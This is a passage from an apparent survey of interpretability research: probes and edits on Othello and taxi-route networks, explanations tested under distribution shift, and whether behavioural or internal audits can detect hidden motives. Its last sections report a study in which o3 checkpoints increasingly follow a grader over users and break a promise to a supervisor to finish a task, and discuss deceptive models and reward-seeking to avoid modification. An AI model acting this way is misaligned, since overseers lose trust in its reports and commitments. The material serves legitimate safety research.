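In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the experiments with probes and edits on variants of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can produce a different board than under the standard rules. They also trained some networks on two games at once. In these networks, vectors from a probe for one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as vectors from the matching probe.

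They also scrambled the names of the squares in one version of Othello. In a network trained on both versions, the two sets of probe vectors seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is identical. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. The network had therefore learned much the same board for both versions.

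Chawla and colleagues' most relevant result for causal models concerns lists of moves that are legal in two games. They found a mechanism in the network's middle layers that represents which game is being played, and they could control which rules the network applied by changing that mechanism's activations. This network represents and uses a variable that distinguishes the two sets of rules, although it was trained on both.

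In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) probed for the rules of the game rather than the board state. Their linear probes accurately separated legal moves from several kinds of illegal move. They have not yet tested whether changing the information the probes detect changes what the network does.

### What a successful probe leaves open

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board, so any network that stores the moves contains enough information to work out the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could do this by replaying the game, even if the network itself never computes the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility about the first Othello probes.

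Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for linguistic probes. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned labels invented after its training, so the probe itself has to learn which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

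Suppose a linear probe and a large nonlinear probe both identify parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy. When trained to predict random labels assigned to the words instead, the linear probe reaches 70 per cent and the nonlinear probe 95 per cent. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are therefore 27 and 2 points. The nonlinear probe could have learned almost any labelling of the words, so its success is poor evidence that the network organises words by part of speech.

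High selectivity is evidence that information is easy to read from a network, but the network may not use it. In an extreme case, probes of the untrained Othello network classified about 74 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 53 per cent for always answering "empty", although the network almost never predicted a legal move. Its random connections had preserved some information about the moves, but the network did not use it to play Othello.

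### A street map that does not fit together

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and then a compass direction for each step. One transformer was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the distances, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three nearly always predicted a valid turn, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

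Valid turns are weak evidence that a model has an internal map. Suppose, by analogy, that two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the discs, would still make nearly all valid moves, because more than 99 per cent of the possible positions have no full column.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer sequences. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the same continuations should be valid after both. The compression score is the share of such cases in which the network treats the two routes alike. Some continuations are valid from one place but not from another, and distinction recall is the share of these differences that the network reproduces. Vafa and colleagues also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with randomly chosen valid ones.

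| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid next turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current corner | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

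The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, about a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour. The first network failed on almost a third of its routes, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Size does not explain the difference between the networks, since the second was as large as the third. The random walks probably helped because they covered many more ways of reaching each corner, although they were also about three times as numerous as the routes with altered distances.

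The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm followed the true map and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The resulting maps had streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

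The map in this comparison came from the network trained on random walks, the same network that coped with detours. A network can therefore be quite robust even though its outputs do not fit any possible map. The strictness of the compression test may partly explain this, since one wrongly accepted continuation counts as a failure. The detours were also a fairly mild test, because they put the taxi in an unexpected place but left the streets unchanged. Closing a street would have changed which routes were valid, and a system would have had to use information about the closure to adapt.

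Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games still produced near-perfect games when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on championship games failed almost immediately, and usually did not treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent. Yet nonlinear probes had read about 90 per cent of squares correctly from the championship network. Since the random games outnumbered the championship games by almost 180 to 1, the amount of training data may matter as much as the kind of game.

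### From orbits to forces

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on the positions of simulated planets, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems outside its training data.

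They then trained the network further on a small set of examples labelled with the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few such examples. This one predicted the forces poorly, and the best-fitting formula they found for its predictions made no physical sense. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems they used.

They call their general method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations. It examines which patterns a network tends to learn from a small amount of new data. For Othello, the procedure would be to give every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and record its predictions for other lists of moves. After many repetitions with new labels, the researcher computes two scores:

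respecting state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

Both scores are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tended to group different boards together if they had the same legal next moves. This is unsurprising, since the networks were trained only to predict moves.

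The orbit network's training did not require Newton's law either, because ellipses are enough to predict orbits that nothing disturbs. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, then by Newton's law a planet on a circular orbit would move onto an ellipse that, at its closest point, brought it to a third of its former distance from the sun. A rule that only continued the old orbit would fail. The training data contained no such changes, so the network's accuracy is not the kind of robustness that Richens and Everitt's theorem requires, and its failure with forces does not contradict the theorem.

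The result is also weaker evidence about what the network represents than about how it learns new tasks. A planet's acceleration can be estimated from three successive positions, so the network had enough information to work out the direction of the force. During further training on a few examples, it may have picked up other features first. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data) and its cause was still unclear.

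### Whether edits and shifts are the same intervention

Richens and colleagues object to using edits as evidence of a world model. Researchers count an edit as successful if the network then behaves as it should in the altered environment. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming low regret under interventions, which by the earlier theorem already implies a causal model, so the reasoning risks being circular. They add that when researchers have trained a probe, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

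The charge of circularity depends on whether editing an activation is the same intervention as changing the environment. Let h(x) be the network's internal board after a list of moves x, and let g be the part of the network that turns this board into predictions. Then:

change in the environment: g(h(x)) becomes g(h(x′))

edit to the activations: g(h(x)) becomes g(h(x) + v)

Changing the input from x to x′ has the same effect as adding v to the activation h(x) if h(x′) = h(x) + v, but often no such x′ exists. Some boards can't be reached by any list of legal moves, so only an edit can test how the network responds to them. Changing the rules of the game, on the other hand, alters how every list of moves leads to a board, and no single edit v has that effect. An Othello-GPT that learned only the standard rules would presumably make mistakes under new ones, even if it responded well to edits.

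A system can also pass one test and fail the other. The lookup table of best actions gives the right answer for every x′ but has no internal board to edit. A network with a good g and a poor h might represent the board incorrectly in unusual games but still predict the right moves when a researcher inserts the correct board.

Experiments with edits are therefore not circular, since Li and colleagues could have found that the edits made no difference. Responding correctly when one disc is flipped at a time is also far less than the theorem requires. The circularity objection is stronger against a proof that capable agents must have a world model, if the proof defines a world model partly by correct behaviour under interventions. That definition already contains part of the conclusion.

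Another weakness of edits is that h(x) + v may be a state the network never reaches by itself. The network's response could then come from a mechanism it doesn't use in ordinary play. Interchange interventions reduce this risk because they copy activations from a real input, although combining two runs can still produce an unusual state.

### Robust or not, decodable or not

The table sorts the Othello and taxi networks by whether they coped with unexpected moves or turns, and by whether a probe could read the board or the taxi's location.

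| | Probe finds the state | Probe does not find the state |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Othello-GPT trained on random games; taxi network trained on random walks | no trained network; the lookup table, as a constructed case |
| Not robust | Othello-GPT trained on championship games; taxi networks trained on shortest routes | untrained taxi network |

It is hard to show that a robust trained network lacks a world model, because a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong probe. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT lacked one. The untrained taxi network is a trivial case of failing both tests, with valid turns 3 per cent of the time and a location probe that was right 10 per cent of the time. The orbit network may be a more interesting case. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that the forces failed to emerge in its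 internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues tested what it learned from new examples and did not try to read the forces from its activations.

The left-hand column matters more for the argument from robustness. A location probe succeeded on all three trained taxi networks, but only one could handle detours, so the probe's success could not have identified the robust network. Distinction recall, which uses only a network's outputs, did identify it, at 100 per cent against 20 and 24 for the other two.

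## Using robustness to check interpretability claims

A researcher's explanation of a network can depend on a coincidence in the data, just as the network itself can. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" is masculine or feminine. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the translation masculine. It might detect doctors, in which case the system infers gender from profession, or it might just detect men. Both explanations fit every training sentence, but they make different predictions about new ones:

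| Person in the sentence | Active if the neuron detects doctors | Active if it detects men |
|---|---|---|
| male doctor | yes | yes |
| female doctor | yes | no |
| male cook | no | yes |

An explanation is therefore a hypothesis about how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet, and shifted inputs can test it. Here a researcher starts with a claim about internal structure and checks it against behaviour under shift, whereas the argument so far has inferred internal structure from robust behaviour.

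### Explanations that fit almost any network

To test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Copying the activations of whole units from a run on another input can miss a variable that is spread over many units. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, instead looks for directions in activation space. It copies the activations along candidate directions from the other run, compares the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the directions to reduce errors. The final score, called interchange accuracy, is the share of new interventions that produce the predicted output.

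This method allows only rotations of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The main conditions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can produce every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. If a layer keeps inputs distinct, its activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the variables itself, much as a powerful probe could replay a game of Othello.

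Such maps can also be learned in practice. On the earlier task of completing a sentence with the name that occurs only once, flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, so they are more trustworthy than flexible maps. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and nobody has proved that networks always store variables along straight directions.

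Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unfamiliar inputs.

### Edits that open a dormant path

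Rotations can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a network with three hidden units that outputs its input. The first and third units copy the input and the second is always zero, so an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an input of 7 gives (7, 0, 7). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, and the first unit has no connection to it.

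Suppose a researcher runs the network on 3 and copies information from the run on 7, along the direction that weights the first two units equally. Their sum has to rise from 3 to 7, so each unit rises by 2, and the units now hold (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3, or 7. The network keeps its input in the third unit, which still holds 3, but the result makes it seem that the input is kept along the edited direction. The edit changed the output because it used the difference between the runs in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

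Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They searched for a direction that carried the position of the repeated name in a layer that earlier research had found contributed little to the task. Editing along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average. Replacing the entire layer's activations, which include that direction, slightly strengthened the preference.

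To check for a dormant path, they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. The effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. They also tested a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Its effect was 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the preference on average, and remained at 127.5 per cent after a similar correction. The second direction is therefore a much better candidate for the variable that the model uses.

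Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, dispute the term "illusion" for the first result. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, and they attribute the cases found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that, in the three-unit network, rotating the description of the hidden layer could make the misleading direction the faithful one. This objection is less convincing for GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

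### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar data

Researchers often simplify a network before they explain it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, where each closing bracket had to match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. An attention head located that opening bracket by comparing vectors, which the researchers reduced to a few main dimensions.

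The simplified network, with only four dimensions, made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns. Friedman and colleagues think that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original needed for unfamiliar sequences.

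Another simplification led to the opposite error. The head normally spreads its attention over several brackets, and the researchers made it attend only to the one with the highest score. This version matched the original on everything except sequences nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better. The explanation "the head finds the one matching bracket" therefore overstated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

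The first kind of error also occurred in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one particular head left 75 per cent of the predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61 per cent on languages the network had not seen.

One likely cause is that simplifications keep whatever varies most in the familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example. A network reduced to its two main dimensions could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until at least four dimensions were kept. Simplifying in this way can easily remove a feature that matters mainly on unusual inputs.

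### Predicting errors from a mechanism

If an explanation is right, it should help to predict when the network will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take a causal model of how the network solves a task on ordinary inputs. They used models from earlier interpretability research.
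2. Find the activations that carry the model's variables by distributed alignment search, using pairs of ordinary inputs that the network answers correctly.
3. For each new input, check whether those activations still play their part. If they do, predict that the network's answer is correct.

One task is to decide whether a price lies within a range, for example "Does the following item cost between $6 and $9? Item: $3." The causal model has two variables. P is true when the price is above the lower bound, and Q is true when it is below the upper bound. The answer is "yes" only if both are true.

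Suppose the researchers change the currency symbol and ask whether an item priced at 7 costs between 4 and 8. The network answers "yes". If it used the same mechanism as before, its activations should carry "true" for both P and Q. To check P, the researchers go back to the dollar question above, which the network correctly answers "no" because 3 is below 6. They copy in the activations for P from the new question, and the answer should change to "yes". To check Q, they do the same with a dollar question in which the price is too high. They repeat this with many ordinary questions and average the results:

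score = average over ordinary inputs of P(predicted answer | variable from the new input, everything else from the ordinary input)

A low score means the network's "yes" probably did not come from the known mechanism, so that answer is more likely to be wrong. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. The method can miss errors. If the network misreads a price and wrongly sets P to "true", the copied activations will still be consistent with its answer.

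They compared the method with two kinds of baseline. One used the model's confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its output. The other used probes trained to predict correctness from activations chosen without regard to their causal role, such as those at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

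The table shows one shift for each of the five tasks, with the score on ordinary inputs before the arrow and on shifted inputs after it. The confidence and simulation columns use the best-scoring version in each setting.

| Task | Shift | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | new currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
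| Which name occurs only once? | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Which country is the city in? | different examples in the prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | extra, misleading option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | reworded question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

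Counterfactual simulation improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods across all ten shifts, and it was the best method on eight of them. On ordinary inputs, the probe at the end of the prompt beat simulation on three of the five tasks. A researcher who had compared the methods only on ordinary inputs might have chosen the probe, which did worse than simulation on all five shifts in the table.

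Even when Huang and colleagues trained a correctness probe on the right activations, those for P and Q, its score on the price task fell from 0.955 to 0.693 with the new currency. Simulation may have held up better because it tests what the activations do, while a probe can learn any pattern that accompanies correct answers in the ordinary data.

A variable can also be causally important but predict errors poorly. Some activations in early layers had high interchange accuracy but predicted correctness badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price task, for example, a network might always read the price correctly and then make a mistake in the comparison.

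The method needs a causal model in advance, and the one used for the exam covered little more than how the network selects one of the listed options. The method also needs the network's activations on the shifted input, so it can flag a suspicious answer but does not predict how the network will handle a kind of input it has not yet been run on.

### When a pattern predicts a rule but does not cause it

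Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted that kind of forecast in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using only internal patterns they observed on ordinary inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid sequence was properly nested and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by just counting. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy.

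Sequences such as "())(" distinguish the two rules. The counting rule accepts this sequence because it has as many opening as closing brackets, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third bracket has no opening bracket to match. On such sequences, most networks behaved as if they followed one rule or the other. A few used a cruder rule based on the first bracket, although they did not use it on ordinary sequences.

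In some networks, the researchers found attention heads whose weights separated the forbidden positions from the others. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new sequences. This held within both the two-layer and three-layer networks, and knowing whether a network had such heads helped predict whether it would follow the rule, beyond what its training settings predicted.

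Most of the heads that predicted the nesting rule seem to have interfered with it rather than carried it out. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested the heads' role by making every head spread its attention evenly. The effect depended on the kind of head. "Violation-detecting" heads always gave more weight to forbidden positions, and networks that had them followed the nesting rule less accurately after the edit, as expected if these heads carry out the rule. "Sign-matching" heads, by far the more common kind, favoured forbidden positions only if the sequence also ended in one. Networks with these heads followed the rule more accurately after the edit. Other ways of disabling the heads gave similar results.

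An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose 80 of 100 networks with a sign-matching head follow the nesting rule, compared with 30 of 100 without one. When researchers disable the head in the first group, the number rises to 90:

P(nesting | head) = 0.8

P(nesting | no head) = 0.3

P(nesting | head, do(disable the head)) = 0.9

The first two figures are associations, and the third comes from an intervention. All three are consistent if whatever leads a network to learn nesting also tends to produce the head. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on the new sequences. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to differences in painkiller tolerance, though dyeing someone's hair would not change their tolerance.

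An evaluator can therefore use the head to choose among similarly trained networks without knowing what the head does. An engineer who wants to strengthen the nesting rule does need to know, because adding or protecting the head might weaken the rule. The association may also disappear if developers change the training procedure, for example by rewarding networks for having such heads.

Huang and colleagues' result is better evidence of a mechanism because they chose their variables by intervention before using them to predict errors. Their predictive scores alone would not have shown that the network uses those variables, since the probe at the end of the prompt also predicted errors well on ordinary inputs.

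Interventions also need to be tested under distribution shift. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary sequences by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on ordinary and new sequences were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who had disabled the heads only on ordinary data would have concluded that they hardly mattered. The networks may have had backup mechanisms that worked on familiar sequences but not on new ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), argues that an intervention can establish only how an edit affects some measure of behaviour over a particular set of prompts.

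### Three checks under shift

Researchers can use a distribution shift to check whether the network stays robust, whether the explanation stays accurate, or whether the explanation predicts where the network will fail. These checks can give different results. The classifiers of cows and camels and Friedman and colleagues' bracket network show how:

| Network and explanation | Network robust? | Explanation accurate? | Failures predicted? |
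|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier B "uses the colour of the ground" | no | yes | yes |
| Classifier B "uses the animal's shape" | no | no | no |
| Bracket network "needs only four dimensions", tested on new patterns | yes | no | no, it predicts failures that do not occur |

A network's robustness is weak evidence for or against a particular explanation. Classifier B fails on the beach, but the first explanation predicts this failure. The bracket network succeeds on new patterns, and its success counts against the explanation. Robustness supports an explanation only if the network would probably have failed had the explanation been false.

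The accuracy of the explanation is more relevant to the claim that a network uses a certain variable. The researcher should repeat the interchange interventions on shifted inputs and check whether the outputs still change as predicted. The explanation should also reproduce the network's mistakes. If a simplified model does better than the original network, as it did on the deeply nested sequences, that makes it a worse explanation of the network.

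Predicting failures is the hardest check to pass by accident. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 shifted inputs. The explanation "it always follows the correct rule" is then right about 90 of them. A second explanation predicts 12 errors, 8 of which occur. It misses 2 errors and raises 4 false alarms, so it is right about 94 inputs. They differ by only four points in overall agreement, even though the second explanation finds eight of the ten errors and the first finds none. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

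However, the sign-matching heads show that a pattern can predict failures without causing them. Showing that the network uses a mechanism therefore requires both successful interventions on shifted inputs and correct predictions of failure. If the claim is only that certain networks are likely to fail, correct predictions are enough.

### Scores that hide a failed explanation

Average scores can hide where an explanation fails, just as benchmark averages hide shortcuts. In many interchange interventions, the donor input has the same value for the variable as the original input, so the output should not change. If this is true of 90 out of 100 pairs, a map that has found nothing can score 90 per cent. *PLOT* (2026) therefore scores the pairs in which the variable changes separately from those in which it stays the same. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further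 and divides the inputs into regions where an explanation works and regions where it doesn't. For example, an explanation might hold for prices in dollars but fail for prices in another currency.

The score researchers use to select an explanation can also favour the wrong one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for the same task. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that scored higher on the usual measure of faithfulness did worse on held-out prompts. For one method, changing how the activity of components outside the circuit was replaced raised this figure from 24 to 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

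A drop in faithfulness under shift isn't always meaningful either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that applies a circuit found on one version of a prompt to a second version, then compares it with a circuit found on that second version. Scores vary even when the circuit and the kind of prompt stay the same, so the test first measures how much they vary by chance. On one version, an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model. Faithfulness is measured relative to the gap between those two scores, and because the gap was so small, chance variation on that version was about 122 percentage points.

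### Current standards for explanations

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could become a form of evaluation if its claims met three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which includes holding up when the inputs change. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to anticipate failures. None of the four families of methods they assess meets all three. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They rate concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts labelled by experts, as falsifiable but not predictive.

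Lee and colleagues rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. These networks break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also point out that different features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

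Studies of attention meet none of the standards, according to their assessment. The bracket networks are a partial exception, because their attention patterns did predict behaviour on unseen inputs. But the researchers needed hundreds of networks to establish the link, and most developers have only a few large models to compare.

Some researchers now test reproducibility under shift directly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compares the circuits found for each type of object in ordinary photographs with those found in shifted ones. Overlap was measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Circuits found with a method designed for stability overlapped more than those from the baseline on most of the shifts, but on ImageNet-O, a dataset of unusual images, the overlap varied widely for both methods. A circuit that reappears under shift may still be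 only one of several that perform the same task, and results from He and colleagues suggest that confirming its exact size could take thousands of trials.

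## Whether behavioural tests can replace internal inspection in audits

Auditors of a deployed language model often have to establish what drives its behaviour. Suppose a model keeps a promise to its supervisor during a test. If it did so because the supervisor wanted honesty, it will probably keep such promises in ordinary use, but if it did so because it expected the test to reward honesty, it may break them when it expects a different reward. An auditor with black-box access can look for this difference only by sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so the auditor can also use probes, edit activations or train the model further.

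### The case for each kind of access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. The same black-box tests work on models of any design, and auditors can easily repeat them. Black-box access is also less risky for developers than sharing the weights. The tests also measure the outcome that matters. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. An evaluator can estimate that propensity without knowing the mechanism behind it.

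Current interpretability is also incomplete. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that it has flaws as serious as those of behavioural testing. Nanda used to share the common view that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but could not so easily fake its internal states. One problem is that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap, and the best tools for separating them introduce errors. Another is that it is very hard to prove a model isn't deceptive, because an auditor who has explained 99 per cent of it and found no deception still doesn't know what the remaining 1 per cent does.

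On the other side, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on behavioural tests alone, because access to the weights allows stronger attacks on the model. For example, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside models might also let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. At present, developers can learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding it.

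Searching for failures one at a time is a poor way to find rare ones. A model that does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000 would probably pass a test of 1,000 conversations, but at a million conversations a day, users would encounter about ten cases daily.

Nanda does not think behavioural tests are highly reliable either, and recommends using both approaches because they may fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss a hidden motive 20 per cent of the time and internal inspection misses it 30 per cent of the time. Both miss it only 6 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if inspection fails whenever the tests do, which is no better than using the tests alone. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team has since stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models and prefers methods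 it can check on concrete tasks.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart, just as ordinary records could not tell the two clinics apart.

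The researchers separated them by making the model believe that the grader and the users disagree:

1. They used a language model to write about 9,200 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world. There, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
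3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and counted how often each used a given style.

The result is a gap between two rates:

gap = P(style | grader prefers it, users prefer the opposite) − P(style | users prefer it, grader prefers the opposite)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences and negative if it follows the users'. The documents described only what each party prefers and never showed AI models acting on those preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. If Højmark and colleagues had put the preferences in the prompt instead, the model might have treated them as false or detected that it was being tested.

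The method needs two opposed parties because a model's beliefs about what one party wants can affect its beliefs about what another wants. In an early version, the documents described the preferences of a single party. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A tester might have wrongly inferred that the model served the EU.

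To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, but it means a slight lean towards one party is weak evidence about whom a model serves.

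They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at successive stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed much less. The researchers found that the result could not be explained by later checkpoints simply being better at absorbing the documents, or by the other alternatives they examined.

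Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

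| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in rates | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The two copies of each checkpoint started with the same weights and faced the same task, so the difference in their behaviour is good evidence that beliefs about who wants what affect that behaviour. This causal claim about something internal required no probe or circuit. But the auditor must be able to retrain the model, which ordinary query access does not allow. Nanda counts inserting false beliefs by retraining as a black-box method because the auditor then judges the model by its outputs, but an audit that bars outsiders from retraining would still rule it out.

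The experiment does not show why the model tracks the grader. The model might value high scores for their own sake, or it might seek them to avoid modification while it pursues another goal. These motives lead to the same behaviour while the grader has power over the model, but may lead to very different behaviour afterwards. The gap also does not show how the network stores or uses the belief, because different circuits could produce it.

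A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. On some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents, so a reward-seeking model might have shown no gap there. The method also compares only parties the auditor has thought of, so it might miss a model that served someone else. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their figures describe checkpoints without safety training rather than a finished product.

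### Good scores on a familiar test

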